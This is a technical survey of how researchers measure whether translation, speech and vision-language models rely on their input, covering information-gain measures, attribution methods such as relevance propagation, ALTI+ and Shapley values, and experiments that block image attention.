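The average gain is 0.67 bits, which isn't typical of any of the three tokens. The input is decisive for the first, makes no difference to the second and hurts the prediction of the third. A negative gain isn't necessarily a fault, because evidence is sometimes misleading, and even an exact model then predicts worse with the input than without it. For example, if a yellow banana looks green in poor light, the photograph should make "yellow" less likely.

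If these three tokens are part of a 100-token text and the input makes no difference to the other 97, the average gain drops to 0.02 bits. If the model ignored the input at the first of the three, the average would be −0.01 bits. A change of 0.03 bits is easy to miss, yet that token might be the one number the model had to read from a diagram. Real texts resemble this example, since Huang and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both found that only a few tokens depend strongly on the image.

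What the formula measures also depends on which token goes into it. *PEAR* (2026), a reinforcement learning method for vision-language models, compares the two probabilities of the token the model generated. Over tokens sampled with the image present, the average gain is exactly the KL divergence between the two predictions, so it measures sensitivity to the image. Measuring the benefit from the image requires the correct token, and therefore a reference text.

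### From whole sentences to single words

Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues (2020), in *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it*, add up the gain over each sentence and average over a test set. They call the result cross-mutual information:

$$\mathrm{XMI}(X \to Y) = H_{q_{\mathrm{LM}}}(Y) - H_{q_{\mathrm{MT}}}(Y \mid X)$$

The first term is a language model's loss on the target sentences, and the second is a translation system's loss on the same sentences. They wanted a measure that was comparable across target languages, which BLEU is not, partly because languages use different numbers of words for the same meaning. They trained 40 systems, from English into 20 other European languages and back, on the same 190,733 sentences from the European Parliament.

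| Direction | Loss without the source (bits per sentence) | Loss with the source | Cross-mutual information | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | 154.2 | 57.3 | 96.9 | 43.5 |
| Out of English | 159.6 | 57.5 | 102.1 | 38.7 |

The source sentence removes a little over 60% of the uncertainty in translation both into and out of English. BLEU is higher for translation into English, but cross-mutual information is higher in the other direction, and Bugliarello and colleagues conclude that translating out of English is easier on average.

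True mutual information is symmetric, so English and Finnish sentences share the same number of bits whichever one is the source. The gap of about 5 bits must therefore come from the error penalties. The loss with the source is almost equal in the two directions, so nearly all of the gap is in the language models' loss. Systems translating out of English may make better use of the source, or the language models for the other languages may be worse. Bugliarello and colleagues acknowledge that their measure "mostly highlights models' shortcomings".

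Fernandes and colleagues adapted the measure to a narrower question: how much do the surrounding sentences $C$ add once the model has the sentence to translate? Their conditional cross-mutual information is

$$\mathrm{CXMI}(C \to Y \mid X) = H_q(Y \mid X) - H_q(Y \mid X, C)$$

Both terms come from one model, which was trained with varying numbers of context sentences so that it could translate with or without them. In English-to-German translation, the first context sentence brought the largest gain. Further sentences added little, and extra source sentences sometimes reduced the gain. Earlier sentences of the translation helped slightly more than earlier source sentences. A model pretrained on about 82 million sentence pairs barely used the earlier source sentences.

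To check the measure, they compared the gain on each example with whether the context turned a wrong choice into a right one in a contrastive test. The correlation was about 0.37 for German pronouns, 0.32 for French pronouns and 0.21 for consistent word choice in French. We shouldn't expect a much higher correlation, because the gain covers every word in the sentence, while the test depends on one or two.

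*When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) computes the gain for each word, using TED talks in English and 14 other languages. Sorting the words with the highest gains by hand showed that many were pronouns whose gender depends on a noun in an earlier sentence, or polite and familiar forms of "you". Others were words that English leaves out. For example, after "They're the ones who know what society is going to be like", a Turkish translation of "I don't" has to repeat the verb "know". Some were also verb forms, which earlier tests of context had not covered.

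The paper then introduces automatic taggers for these groups and reports higher gains on tagged words than on untagged ones. This only weakly supports the measure, since high gains had suggested the groups in the first place. But the method does show where context matters, which a corpus average can't do.

### What a model could use

Mutual information is sometimes the wrong standard. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the plans it describes, but an opponent who can't decrypt it learns nothing. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses this example to motivate a measure that depends on the predictor. Choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, such as all models of a given size and design. The usable information is

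$$\min_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(y)\big] \;-\; \min_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(y \mid x)\big]$$

where each term is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach, without the input and with it. If the family has no limits, this is ordinary mutual information.

Under this restriction, processing a signal can increase its usable information, even though it can't increase the signal's mutual information with the text. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that decrypting a message does this. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that the usable information from $X$ to $Y$ generally differs from that from $Y$ to $X$, and that a representation can encode something in such a complicated form that little of it is usable.

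This gives a standard for judging how much a model relies on its input. Suppose the best model of a certain kind gains 2 bits per token from a recording, and another model of that kind gains 0.5. The second model fails to use 1.5 bits that a model of its kind could get from the recording. The best model is hard to find, so in practice researchers train one and hope that it comes close. If training tends to produce models that neglect their input, the estimate of how much information is usable will be too low.

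### Where the input-free prediction comes from

A conditional model has no ready-made value for $p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$. There are three common ways to get one.

| Input-free prediction | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A separate language model | Its training was for this task, so it usually predicts text well | It differs from the main model in more than the input |
| The same model with its input masked | If the model ignores its input, the gain is zero at every token | The model may never have met a masked input in training |
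| An auxiliary decoder that shares weights with the main one | It is closer to the main model than a separate language model is | Its quality depends on what it shares and whether it had its own training |

The second row shows why Fernandes and colleagues used one model for both terms. With two models, a difference in architecture or even in random starting weights could produce a gain unrelated to the context. Their model was also trained to translate without context. But a translation model is not normally trained to translate without a source sentence, so masking the source gives it unfamiliar input.

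Ma, Li and Koehn (2018), in *An Analysis of Source Context Dependency in Neural Machine Translation*, ran an auxiliary decoder beside the main one. It had the same weights and received the same preceding words, but they replaced its source information with a vector of zeros at every step. Their models were recurrent, meaning that the decoder passes an internal state from each word to the next. The auxiliary decoder needed its own state because the main decoder's state carried source information from earlier steps.

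They also tested how well this decoder works as a language model. The table compares its perplexity (2 to the power of the average loss in bits) with that of an ordinary recurrent language model. The last column converts the ratio of the two perplexities into bits.

| Test texts | Language model | Auxiliary decoder | Difference in bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union law | 19.8 | 44.0 | 1.2 |
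| Medical documents | 19.2 | 51.9 | 1.4 |
| Koran translations | 19.6 | 103.7 | 2.4 |
| Software documentation | 30.9 | 57.1 | 0.9 |

If we computed the gain with the auxiliary decoder, it would be larger by the amounts in the last column. On the Koran translations, this decoder did worse than a model that uses only the previous word, so part of any apparent gain from the source would arise because feeding the decoder zeros worsens its predictions.

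Ma and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the main and auxiliary predictions, not the gain. Their results by type of word were plausible. In German-to-English translation, numbers depended strongly on the source, while prepositions and particles depended on it much less. The fragment "onics" after "electr" hardly depended on it. Dependence was also lower in longer sentences.

Their results on unfamiliar subject matter are harder to interpret. Five models were each trained on a different kind of text, and each had its highest average score on that kind. Ma and colleagues suggest that failing to use the source may be a main reason translation breaks down on other kinds of text. But the law-trained model's score fell only from 3.96 on legal texts to 3.82 on film subtitles, while BLEU for the same task, taken from an earlier study by Koehn and Knowles, fell from 31.1 to 2.8. A model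 trained on all five kinds of text scored only 2.59 on legal texts, although its BLEU there, from the same earlier study, was also 31.1. So the source can strongly affect even a bad translation, and a model can translate well with a lower score.

Voita and colleagues make the more basic objection that the main decoder may have used the source even when an auxiliary decoder makes the same prediction without it. Suppose a translation has reached "New" and the source contains "New York". Either the prefix or the source is enough to predict "York", so the main decoder may have relied on either. A gain of zero means only that the input was unnecessary for that prediction. The model may still have used the input for the second token in the worked example, which had a probability of 0.9 both with and without it.

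Miao and colleagues train their auxiliary language model jointly with the translation system. The two models share word vectors and the final output layer, partly to make the language model resemble the translation system's own language prior. Miao and colleagues use the difference between the two models' probabilities, rather than their ratio, as a margin in training.

### The language model inside a speech recogniser

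Engineers can use the input-free prediction to adapt a speech recogniser to a new subject without new recordings. A recogniser learns the language statistics of its training transcripts along with the sounds. Engineers can add a language model trained on text about the new subject, but the old statistics remain. Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2020), in *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*, estimate these old statistics, which they call the internal language model, and subtract them when the recogniser chooses its words.

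The exact internal language model is an average of the recogniser's predictions over every possible recording:

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \sum_x p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\, p(x \mid y_{<t})$$

Nobody can compute this sum. Meng and colleagues instead set the acoustic part of the network to zero and read off the prediction. To see when this is reasonable, write $f$ for the vector that represents the sound and $g$ for the vector that represents the preceding text. The recogniser adds them and passes the sum through a function $J$ to get a score for each token. If

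$$J(f + g) \approx J(f) + J(g)$$

then sound and text make separate contributions to the scores, and removing $f$ leaves the contribution of the text. *Internal Language Model Training for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2021) states the same condition. It can hold only approximately in these networks, because $J$ contains a non-linear step.

Replacing the encoder's output with zero makes sense only if zero resembles what the decoder normally receives. *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2022) argues that it does for speech similar to the training data, because a normalisation layer probably keeps the encoder's output centred on zero. The paper warns that the internal language model's behaviour becomes unpredictable for speech unlike that data.

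Meng and colleagues tested the method on recognisers trained on 30,000 hours of speech. It reduced word errors by up to 15.5% on speech from a new domain and up to 6.8% on speech from a familiar one, compared with adding an external language model and subtracting nothing. It also consistently outperformed a method that subtracts a separate language model trained on the same transcripts.

This result need not conflict with the poor perplexities that Ma and colleagues found, because the two studies tested different things. A separate language model may predict text better but still poorly describe what the recogniser has learned. We want the best available language model when estimating how many bits the input contributes, but to correct a particular model's language prior we want that model's own prediction, even if it's a bad one. Meng and colleagues show that their estimate is useful for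 this correction, though fewer errors are only indirect evidence that the estimate is accurate.

### Does the image matter less as the text grows?

Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, applied the same comparison to image captions. They introduced M3ID, a decoding rule that favours tokens the image makes more likely, and based it on a measure of how much each prediction depends on the image. The measure is the Hellinger distance between the prediction with the image, $p$, and the prediction without it, $q$:

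$$D_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_{v} \left(\sqrt{p(v)} - \sqrt{q(v)}\right)^2}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. The distance is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. Like the KL divergence, it measures sensitivity, but it isn't expressed in bits. For the hypothetical photograph of a blue banana that moves the model from "yellow" to "green", the distance is about 0.57, although the benefit is zero. One advantage of the distance is that we can compute it without a correct answer.

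In captions written by the vision-language model LLaVA, the average distance fell steadily as the caption grew. Favero and colleagues fitted an exponential curve with a decay rate of 0.016 per token, so dependence on the image halves about every 43 tokens. They also ranked the model's first choice with the image among its choices without the image, and the average rank approached 1 after about 30 tokens. They conclude that by then the model behaves, on average, like a language model with no image.

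An average doesn't support such a strong conclusion. If nine tokens in ten have rank 1 and the tenth has rank 2, the average rank is 1.1, but the tenth token could be the name of an object that the model would have got wrong without the picture.

Even a model that uses its input well should depend somewhat less on the image as the caption grows. Favero and colleagues give the example "The image shows a man, likely a chef, standing in a kitchen", where "kitchen" is likely even without the picture because the caption has already mentioned a chef. They note that falling dependence isn't a problem if the text already contains everything relevant, and that low dependence doesn't make a token a hallucination. LLaVA named more non-existent objects late in its captions, where dependence was low, but both trends follow position in the text, so they don't show that one causes the other.

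Jian, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Look Again, Think Slowly*, found a similar decline in models that reason in writing before they answer. They measured the same distance on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, removing the image after the model had written a given number of tokens. The models' dependence on the image fell sharply as the reasoning grew longer. Attention to the image fell to 20–30% of its initial level after roughly 300 tokens, though part of that drop may occur because a fixed total of attention is spread over more text. OpenVLThinker, trained from Qwen2.5-VL with reinforcement learning, depended on the image even less than the original model.

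The decline may again be partly legitimate. When Osaka and colleagues blocked the image during written reasoning, accuracy fell less if the model had already written down the colours it needed. Jian and colleagues consider a different case, where a model rechecks its reasoning and would need to look at the picture again to catch a mistake. A model that misread a diagram at the start and then relied only on its written reasoning would show the same falling curve as one that had read the diagram correctly.

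*Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) offers evidence that the image may matter beyond the first word of an answer. It removed all image tokens from a chosen layer onward and found that performance fell more when the cut came earlier. Answers of several tokens suffered markedly more than one-token answers, which the paper attributes to the model using the image repeatedly as it writes. But one early mistake can also spoil everything that follows, so the experiment doesn't show how late in a text the image remains useful. A more direct test would measure the gain from the image on correct words late in a text that name something not yet mentioned, where the prefix can't supply the answer.

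## How much of a prediction can be traced to the input?

When the prefix and the input support the same word, as with "York" after "New", the pointwise gain can't show which one the model relied on. Attribution methods instead use the network's internal computations to divide the credit for a single prediction among the tokens the model received.

### Passing relevance backwards

Researchers first developed layer-wise relevance propagation for image models, and Voita and colleagues extended it to translation. The method starts from the score of the model's top choice for the next token, before the softmax function turns scores into probabilities. It passes this score back through the network, layer by layer, until all of it has reached the input tokens. The amount that arrives at a unit is the unit's relevance. The total must stay the same at every layer, which is the conservation rule:

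$$\sum_i R_i^{(l)} = f \quad \text{for every layer } l$$

Here $f$ is the score and $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $l$. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance among the units that feed into it. If unit $i$ has the value $x_i$ and the connection has the weight $w_{ij}$, then $i$ contributes $x_i w_{ij}$ to $j$. Voita and colleagues count only positive contributions, so (leaving out bias terms) the fraction that $i$ receives is

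$$v_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\, x_i w_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\, x_k w_{kj})}$$

In an invented single-layer network, one unit computes the score of "sleeps" after the prefix "The cat" in a translation of "Die Katze schläft". For simplicity, each word has one value. The table applies this rule and two other versions of the method to this network.

| Word | Contribution to the score | Positive only | In proportion to signed contributions | Positive and negative weighted equally |
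|---|---|---|---|---|
| schläft (source) | 3.0 | 60% | 75% | 30% |
| Katze (source) | 0.5 | 10% | 12.5% | 5% |
| cat (prefix) | 1.5 | 30% | 37.5% | 15% |
| The (prefix) | −1.0 | 0% | −25% | 50% |
| Source share | | 70% | 87.5% | 35% |

In each version, the four words' contributions add up to the score of 4.0, but the source share ranges from 35% to 87.5%. Conservation fixes only the total, so many different divisions satisfy it. Voita and colleagues rejected equal weighting after looking at some of the results because the patterns did not seem reasonable.

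In a real encoder-decoder model, every decoder layer also reads the encoder's output through cross-attention, so part of the relevance leaks to the encoder at each layer. Suppose there are two decoder layers. The upper one sends 30% of the relevance to the encoder and 70% to the layer below. The lower one sends 40% of what it receives to the encoder, which is 28% of the total, and the remaining 42% reaches the prefix. The source share is then 58%, and the encoder's own layers divide it among the source words. For every prediction,

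$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

The first token has no prefix, so its source share is 100% by definition.

Softmax and layer normalisation aren't simple weighted sums, so Voita and colleagues approximate them by linear functions and divide up the terms. *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that attention weights and normalisation statistics depend on the input, which breaks conservation of relevance unless a method has special rules for them. Some methods hold both fixed during the backward pass. AttnLRP also sends relevance through the attention weights, and *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies AttnLRP's rules to models that take images.

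This choice affects the source share. The prefix "The cat" helps determine that cross-attention selects "schläft". A method that holds the attention weights fixed leaves out this influence and attributes to the source everything that cross-attention retrieves.

Implementations can also leave out parts of the network. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions for Transformers passed no relevance through the feed-forward blocks. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that conservation fails if a method ignores the relevance of the position embeddings, the vectors that encode word order.

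### Source share by position and amount of data

Voita and colleagues trained English-to-French models and averaged the shares over 1,000 sentence pairs with the same source length and the same target length, for example 20 and 23 tokens. The source share fell as the translation grew and dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence token, which the model apparently predicts mostly from what it has already written. They suggest that as the prefix gets longer, there is less doubt about which source words to use, and the model has to attend more to the prefix to stay fluent.

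Some of the gradual decline in the source's share may occur because the prefix gains a token at every step while the source stays the same length. Each new token can take part of the fixed total, so the source's share can fall even if its absolute contribution stays the same.

They also measured how widely relevance was spread across the source tokens. The spread increased until about two thirds of the translation was complete, then narrowed. The exceptions were the final punctuation mark and the end-of-sentence token, for which the spread was very wide because the model still drew on the source but not on any particular word.

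The amount of training data had a clearer effect. Voita and colleagues trained models on 1, 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and 30 million sentence pairs. Models trained on more data generally had a higher source share and concentrated it on fewer source tokens. Differences in token counts can't explain this, because the comparison holds sentence length and position constant. However, the experiment covers only one language pair and one architecture, and the source share also rises and falls within a single training run.

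### Why attention weights can mislead

The weights that cross-attention gives to the source tokens seem to offer a much simpler measure. But they always sum to one, even when the prediction needs nothing from the source. The output of one attention head is

$$z_t = \sum_j \alpha_{t,j}\, v_j$$

where $\alpha_{t,j}$ is the weight on source token $j$ and $v_j$ is a vector computed from that token. If $v_j$ is close to zero, even a weight of 0.9 adds almost nothing.

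Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found that in German-to-English models, the vector for the source's end-of-sentence marker had a length near zero. In one of five training runs, the final punctuation mark had the near-zero vector instead. The decoder adds the attention output to a state computed from the prefix, so heavy attention to such a token leaves that state almost unchanged. The models make use of this, which lets them skip the source while their attention weights on it still add up to 100%.

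To check this, they measured the contributions of source and prefix separately by adding noise. They disturbed every source embedding (the vector that represents a token at the start of the network) by random noise scaled to 1% of the embedding's length. They repeated this $N$ times and recorded the variance of the output token's probability:

$$C_S(y_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \hat{x}^{\,n}) - \bar{p}\Big)^2$$

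Here $\hat{x}^{\,n}$ is the $n$th noisy source and $\bar{p}$ is the average probability. They then did the same for the prefix, with the source intact. In a sentence beginning "Commissioner, ladies and gentlemen", the prefix contributed heavily to "gentlemen". Of the three tokens in the surname "Burtone", the first depended almost entirely on the source, while the later two also depended on the tokens before them.

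Words with a large prefix contribution tended to have heavy attention on the final source tokens. Across the dataset, these tokens received more than half of the attention for 49.1% of prepositions and similar words, compared with 6.8% of numbers. This agrees with what Ma and colleagues found by a different method.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that attention weights explain much of the model's behaviour, provided we know which tokens the model attends to when it is making little use of the source. Someone who didn't know this would mistake the weight on those tokens for evidence that the model was using the source.

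The noise test also has a weakness, because it measures only the response to very small changes. If the model is almost certain of a word, slight noise in either the source or the prefix may not change the word's probability. Both measured contributions are then close to zero, although the model must have based its prediction on something.

### Measuring contributions by distance

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, introduced ALTI+, which corrects for empty vectors. It writes the output of each attention block as a sum of vectors, one from each token the block reads and one from the state that bypasses the attention step. A vector's contribution depends on how close it is to the sum:

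$$c_j = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \|s\|_1 - \|s - u_j\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\; \|s\|_1 - \|s - u_k\|_1\big)}$$

where $s$ is the output, $u_j$ is one of the vectors in the sum, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose the source supplies $(3, 1)$ and the prefix $(1, 0)$. The output is $(4, 1)$, with a length of 5. The source's vector is at a distance of 1 from it and the prefix's at a distance of 4, so the contributions are 4/5 and 1/5.

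ALTI+ then multiplies these contributions along every path from an input token to the last decoder layer and adds up the products. *Unveiling the Role of Pretraining in Direct Speech Translation* (2024) uses the resulting source share to track speech translation models during training.

One test of such a measure is whether it links each output word to the source word that human annotators matched it with. In the best layer, raw attention weights had an error rate of 47.7%, and ALTI+ contributions had 38.8%. The improvement is modest, and agreement with annotators doesn't prove that an attribution is correct. A model may predict "gentlemen" from "ladies and" even though an annotator would link it to a German word.

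Ferrando and colleagues also applied the method to M2M, a translation model that covers 100 languages. The source share was much lower when the model translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa, which had little training data, than in the opposite direction. For English with French or Spanish, the share was similar in both directions. They suggest that a prefix in a language with little training data acts like a corrupted prefix and makes the model rely less on the source, but they say this needs further research.

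ALTI+ leaves out the decoder's feed-forward blocks and stops before the final step that turns the last layer's state into word probabilities. It therefore gives one set of shares for the whole state and can't show separately what favoured "sleeps" and what favoured "runs".

### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, are another way to divide credit for a prediction among the tokens. A token's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that token is added, taken over every possible order of adding the tokens one by one.

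This handles the "New York" case well. Suppose the model predicts "York" with full confidence if it has either the source or the prefix, and not at all if it has neither. Whichever is added first gets all the credit, so on average each gets half.

In MM-SHAP, Parcalabescu and Frank define the image's share from the Shapley values $\phi_j$ of all tokens:

$$\text{image share} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|}$$

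Because the method uses absolute values, an image counts as used even if it makes the model's answer less likely. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) adapts the method to speech recognisers that receive both sound and video.

MM-SHAP originally covered models that only judge images and text. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) extended it to four models that write text, each with 7 billion parameters. When these models answered questions about photographs, the text accounted for 85 to 97% of the inputs' total contribution to the answer.

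A high text share doesn't necessarily mean that a model hardly uses the photographs and relies on the language prior, because the text includes the question. Even a model that reads colours perfectly needs the question to know whether to give the colour of the car or the number of dogs.

When the models explained their answers, the image's share rose and the text's share fell by 1 to 30 percentage points. The shift was larger when the explanation came before the answer than when it came after. The models may well use the image more when they have to describe it, but the calculation could also contribute to the difference. For a long output, the method averages each input token's positive and negative values over all output tokens before taking absolute values. If an input token makes one word more likely and another less likely, its values can cancel out. This can't happen in a one-word answer,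 so if text tokens change sign more often than image tokens, the averaging alone will give explanations a lower text share.

### What large language models use when they translate

When a large language model is given example translations in its prompt, its predictions can draw on those examples as well as on the source and the prefix. *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins, 2024) uses ALTI, the method on which ALTI+ is based, to estimate how much each of these parts contributes to a prediction. The paper tests Llama-2, a general model, and two versions of Tower, which is Llama-2 with further training for translation. All three models have 7 billion parameters, and every prompt contains five examples.

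The original sentence in each example contributed more than its translation, and earlier examples contributed more than later ones. In models without training on translated text, the first example contributed the most in over 95% of German-to-English cases, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Training on translated text, as in Tower, reduced the influence of the examples. A version given the same amount of extra training on text without translations behaved much like Llama-2, which suggests that Tower relies less on examples because it has already learned the task.

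Some of the advantage of early examples may come from the arithmetic of the method. In these models, each position can read only itself and earlier positions, so early tokens have more paths to the output. In an example with three tokens and two layers, each position takes equal amounts from everything it can read. Multiplying the contributions through both layers then gives the last position 61% from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from the third, although neither layer favours any token.

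Zaranis and colleagues ran two checks on the effect of position. In the first, they put a description of the task before the examples, and it received very little credit despite coming first. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they add up the contributions of all tokens in each part of the input, and the description was only one short sentence. The second check shows more convincingly that content matters as well as position. When they replaced the last example with the test sentence and its correct translation, the advantage of the earlier examples shrank considerably, most of all in the Tower models.

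They also divided each translation into ten equal stretches. In Tower, the source sentence had the largest share throughout, though its share fell near the end. The prefix's share grew as the translation went on, more steeply from English into German than from German into English. This resembles what Voita and colleagues found in much smaller encoder-decoder models.

A low source share in such a model doesn't necessarily mean that the model is over-relying on the language prior, because the output may come from another part of the prompt. In one case, Tower copied the translation from the first example word for word instead of translating the sentence it was given. The source sentence contributed about a quarter as much as that example did. Low source shares signaled hallucinations in Tower but not in Llama-2.

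### A small share can decide the word

Relevance propagation explains one word's score, but the model's prediction depends on how that score compares with other words' scores. In another invented example, the model can predict only "sleeps" or "runs".

| Word | Score from the prefix | Score from the source | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sleeps | 5 | 1 | 6 | 73% |
| runs | 5 | 0 | 5 | 27% |

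The source supplies one sixth (17%) of the score for "sleeps", but without it the two words would be equally likely. The prefix makes both words plausible and favours neither, so dividing the difference between their scores, instead of the score for "sleeps" alone, would give the source a share of 100%.

Different methods can also give conflicting results for the same kind of token. Voita and colleagues used relevance propagation and found that the source's end-of-sentence token influenced the translation far more than any other source token. Ferrando and colleagues found that it contributed almost nothing in cross-attention. The results aren't strictly comparable, because the two studies used different language pairs and Voita and colleagues traced relevance all the way back through the encoder. The treatment of attention may also explain part of the difference, since a method that sends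 relevance through the attention weights can assign high relevance to a token that receives a lot of attention, even if its vector contributes almost nothing.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines cases where relevance propagation disagrees with a direct test that removes one token at a time. That test can also mislead, because when two tokens are redundant, removing either one alone changes nothing. A source share of 60% therefore means little unless the reader knows how it was calculated, and source shares are most useful for comparing models or sentence positions within one method.

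### Cutting the route from the image to the answer

Attribution describes how a prediction came about in a normal run, but researchers have to block a particular route to find out whether the model needed it. Osaka and colleagues did this in their counting experiments with Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which used photographs and synthetic scenes. They blocked only attention to the image and kept the states the model had already computed.

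In a decoder-only model, the question usually follows the image, so the model can copy image information into its internal states for the question before it writes anything. To test this, Osaka and colleagues blocked the question's access to the image and, separately, the answer's access to it.

When the model answered directly, blocking attention from the answer to the image caused no observed loss of accuracy at any layer. Blocking attention from the question to the image did reduce accuracy if the block began before about layer 44 of 64 for the synthetic scenes, or before about layer 24 for the photographs. By the time the answer began, the text positions apparently already held the information needed for it. Low attention to the image during an answer is therefore poor evidence that the model ignores the image.

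Answers with written reasoning, by contrast, lost accuracy when the block began at the first word of the answer. In the synthetic scenes, about two thirds of the loss remained when the block began after 32 tokens, and little remained when it began after 64. A model that received the same instruction to reason but had to answer at once showed no such loss, so the instruction was not the cause.

Another experiment tested whether the visible text alone determines how much the model still needs the image. The model first received a question about an object's position, with the correct answer, and then had to count objects of a given colour in the same part of the scene. Osaka and colleagues fed the first 64 tokens of its counting answer back to it under two conditions. The tokens of the counting question could attend to the image in only one of them. The researchers then blocked the answer's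 access to the image from token 65 onwards.

| Origin of the 64 tokens | Question's access during replay | Accuracy without the later block | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written with access | Allowed | 87% | 81% |
| Written with access | Blocked | 80% | 66% |
| Written without access | Allowed | 83% | 67% |
| Written without access | Blocked | 69% | 33% |

The text is identical within each pair of rows. The later block lowered performance by 6 points when the question had access to the image and by 14 when it didn't. When the text was written without access, the drops were 16 and 36 points, respectively. The model's internal states for the same words must therefore differ in how much they depend on further access, although the experiment does not identify which states are responsible.

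A drop in accuracy might only mean that blocking attention disrupts the model. To test this, Osaka and colleagues replaced the stored image states with those from a recoloured scene that had a different correct count. The model's answers shifted towards the new count if the replacement came before it had written any of the relevant colours, but not if it had already written enough of them to determine the count. Recolouring an irrelevant object reduced accuracy by only about one point. General disruption would not push answers towards one particular wrong number, so the model was using the content of the image.

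The results vary between models. InternVL3-14B showed a similar difference between direct answers and written reasoning, but blocking the question's access had an effect only at the start of the answer. Osaka and colleagues report the replay and recolouring results only for the Qwen model, on synthetic scenes.

### Reading mirages from internal states

If the model can copy an image into text positions, its states there might also indicate whether it used the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues looked for such a sign with their mirage probes, classifiers that predict whether the model gives the same answer with and without the image.

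A classifier could succeed by recognising topics on which a model tends to guess. To make this harder, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times without changing its meaning. They kept a question if at least one version led to a mirage-like answer and at least one did not, then took one example of each kind. The two examples share an image and nearly the same question, so a classifier can't tell them apart by topic.

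They also trained a simple classifier on only the words of the responses. On the scans in VQA-RAD, it was right 62% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 59% for Qwen3-32B-VL, compared with the 75% and 72% already mentioned for classifiers that used the models' internal states. On the college-level questions of MMMU-Pro, the internal-state classifier for Qwen was only 3 points more accurate than the word-based one (57.8% against 54.8%).

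The best single attention head scored higher, at 81%. But Ben-Levi and colleagues chose the best component by its accuracy on the test examples. With so many heads and layers to choose from, some will do well by chance, so this figure is probably too high.

They found no sign of mirages in the vision encoder or in the projection that feeds its output to the language model. This fits the idea that the difference arises later, when the language model processes the image and text together. The evidence is still only correlational, because a classifier can find information in a model's internal state that the model never uses for its answer.

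Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that some mirages rest on an imagined picture and others on text alone. Their evidence comes partly from using GPT-5-mini to label which questions need an image. It labelled 98% of the mirage-like examples from VQA-RAD as needing one, compared with 58% from MMMU-Pro and 50% from MedXpertQA. But it also labelled 99% of the other VQA-RAD examples that way, so the 98% reflects the benchmark more than the mirages. When they trained separate classifiers on questions that did and didn't need an image, accuracy stayed between 58% and 61%. It should have improved if the need for an image separated the two kinds of mirage.

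They then measured how much the question alone helps the model towards the correct answer $a^*$:

$$\text{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid \text{question}) - \log p(a^* \mid \text{“What is the answer?”})$$

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the question made the correct answer less likely. Ben-Levi and colleagues take this as support for imagined pictures on VQA-RAD, since the text there helps little. But the measure covers only the correct answer. A question can also make the model confident in a wrong answer through the language prior, which would produce a negative score without any imagined picture.

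## Why can a model reach a low training loss without using the input?

Training lowers a conditional sequence model's average loss per token, usually the negative log-probability of the correct token. This average weights every token equally, whether it is "the" or the one word a reader needs. Under teacher forcing, the model also receives the correct preceding tokens, which supply information it would otherwise have to take from the input. If a radiology report has already mentioned the left lung, the model can predict a later "left" without the scan.

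### A cheap omission

Take an invented 12-word report: "The scan shows a nodule on the left side of the chest." Suppose the finding is equally likely to be a nodule, a fracture, a mass or a cyst, which gives 2 bits, and the side is equally likely to be left or right, which adds 1 bit. A model needs the scan to predict these 3 bits. The other ten words contribute 9 bits of loss in total, because the radiologist could have phrased the report differently and the scan doesn't show which phrasing they chose.

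| Model | Wording | Finding and side | Total | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the scan | 9 bits | 0 bits | 9 bits | 0.75 bits |
| Ignores the scan | 9 bits | 3 bits | 12 bits | 1.0 bits |

Ignoring the scan adds only a quarter of a bit per token to the loss, but the model then gets both important details, the finding and the side, right in one report out of eight. Even when it gets both wrong, ten of the report's twelve words can match the reference.

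In some tasks, ignoring the input raises the loss a lot. The translation systems of Bugliarello and colleagues, for example, would have nearly three times the loss if they ignored the source sentence. The increase is smallest where the wording is predictable and only a few words depend on the input.

If the input carries any information about the output, a model that ignores it has not reached the lowest possible loss. Redundancy makes the difference in loss small, but something else must keep the model from learning to use the input.

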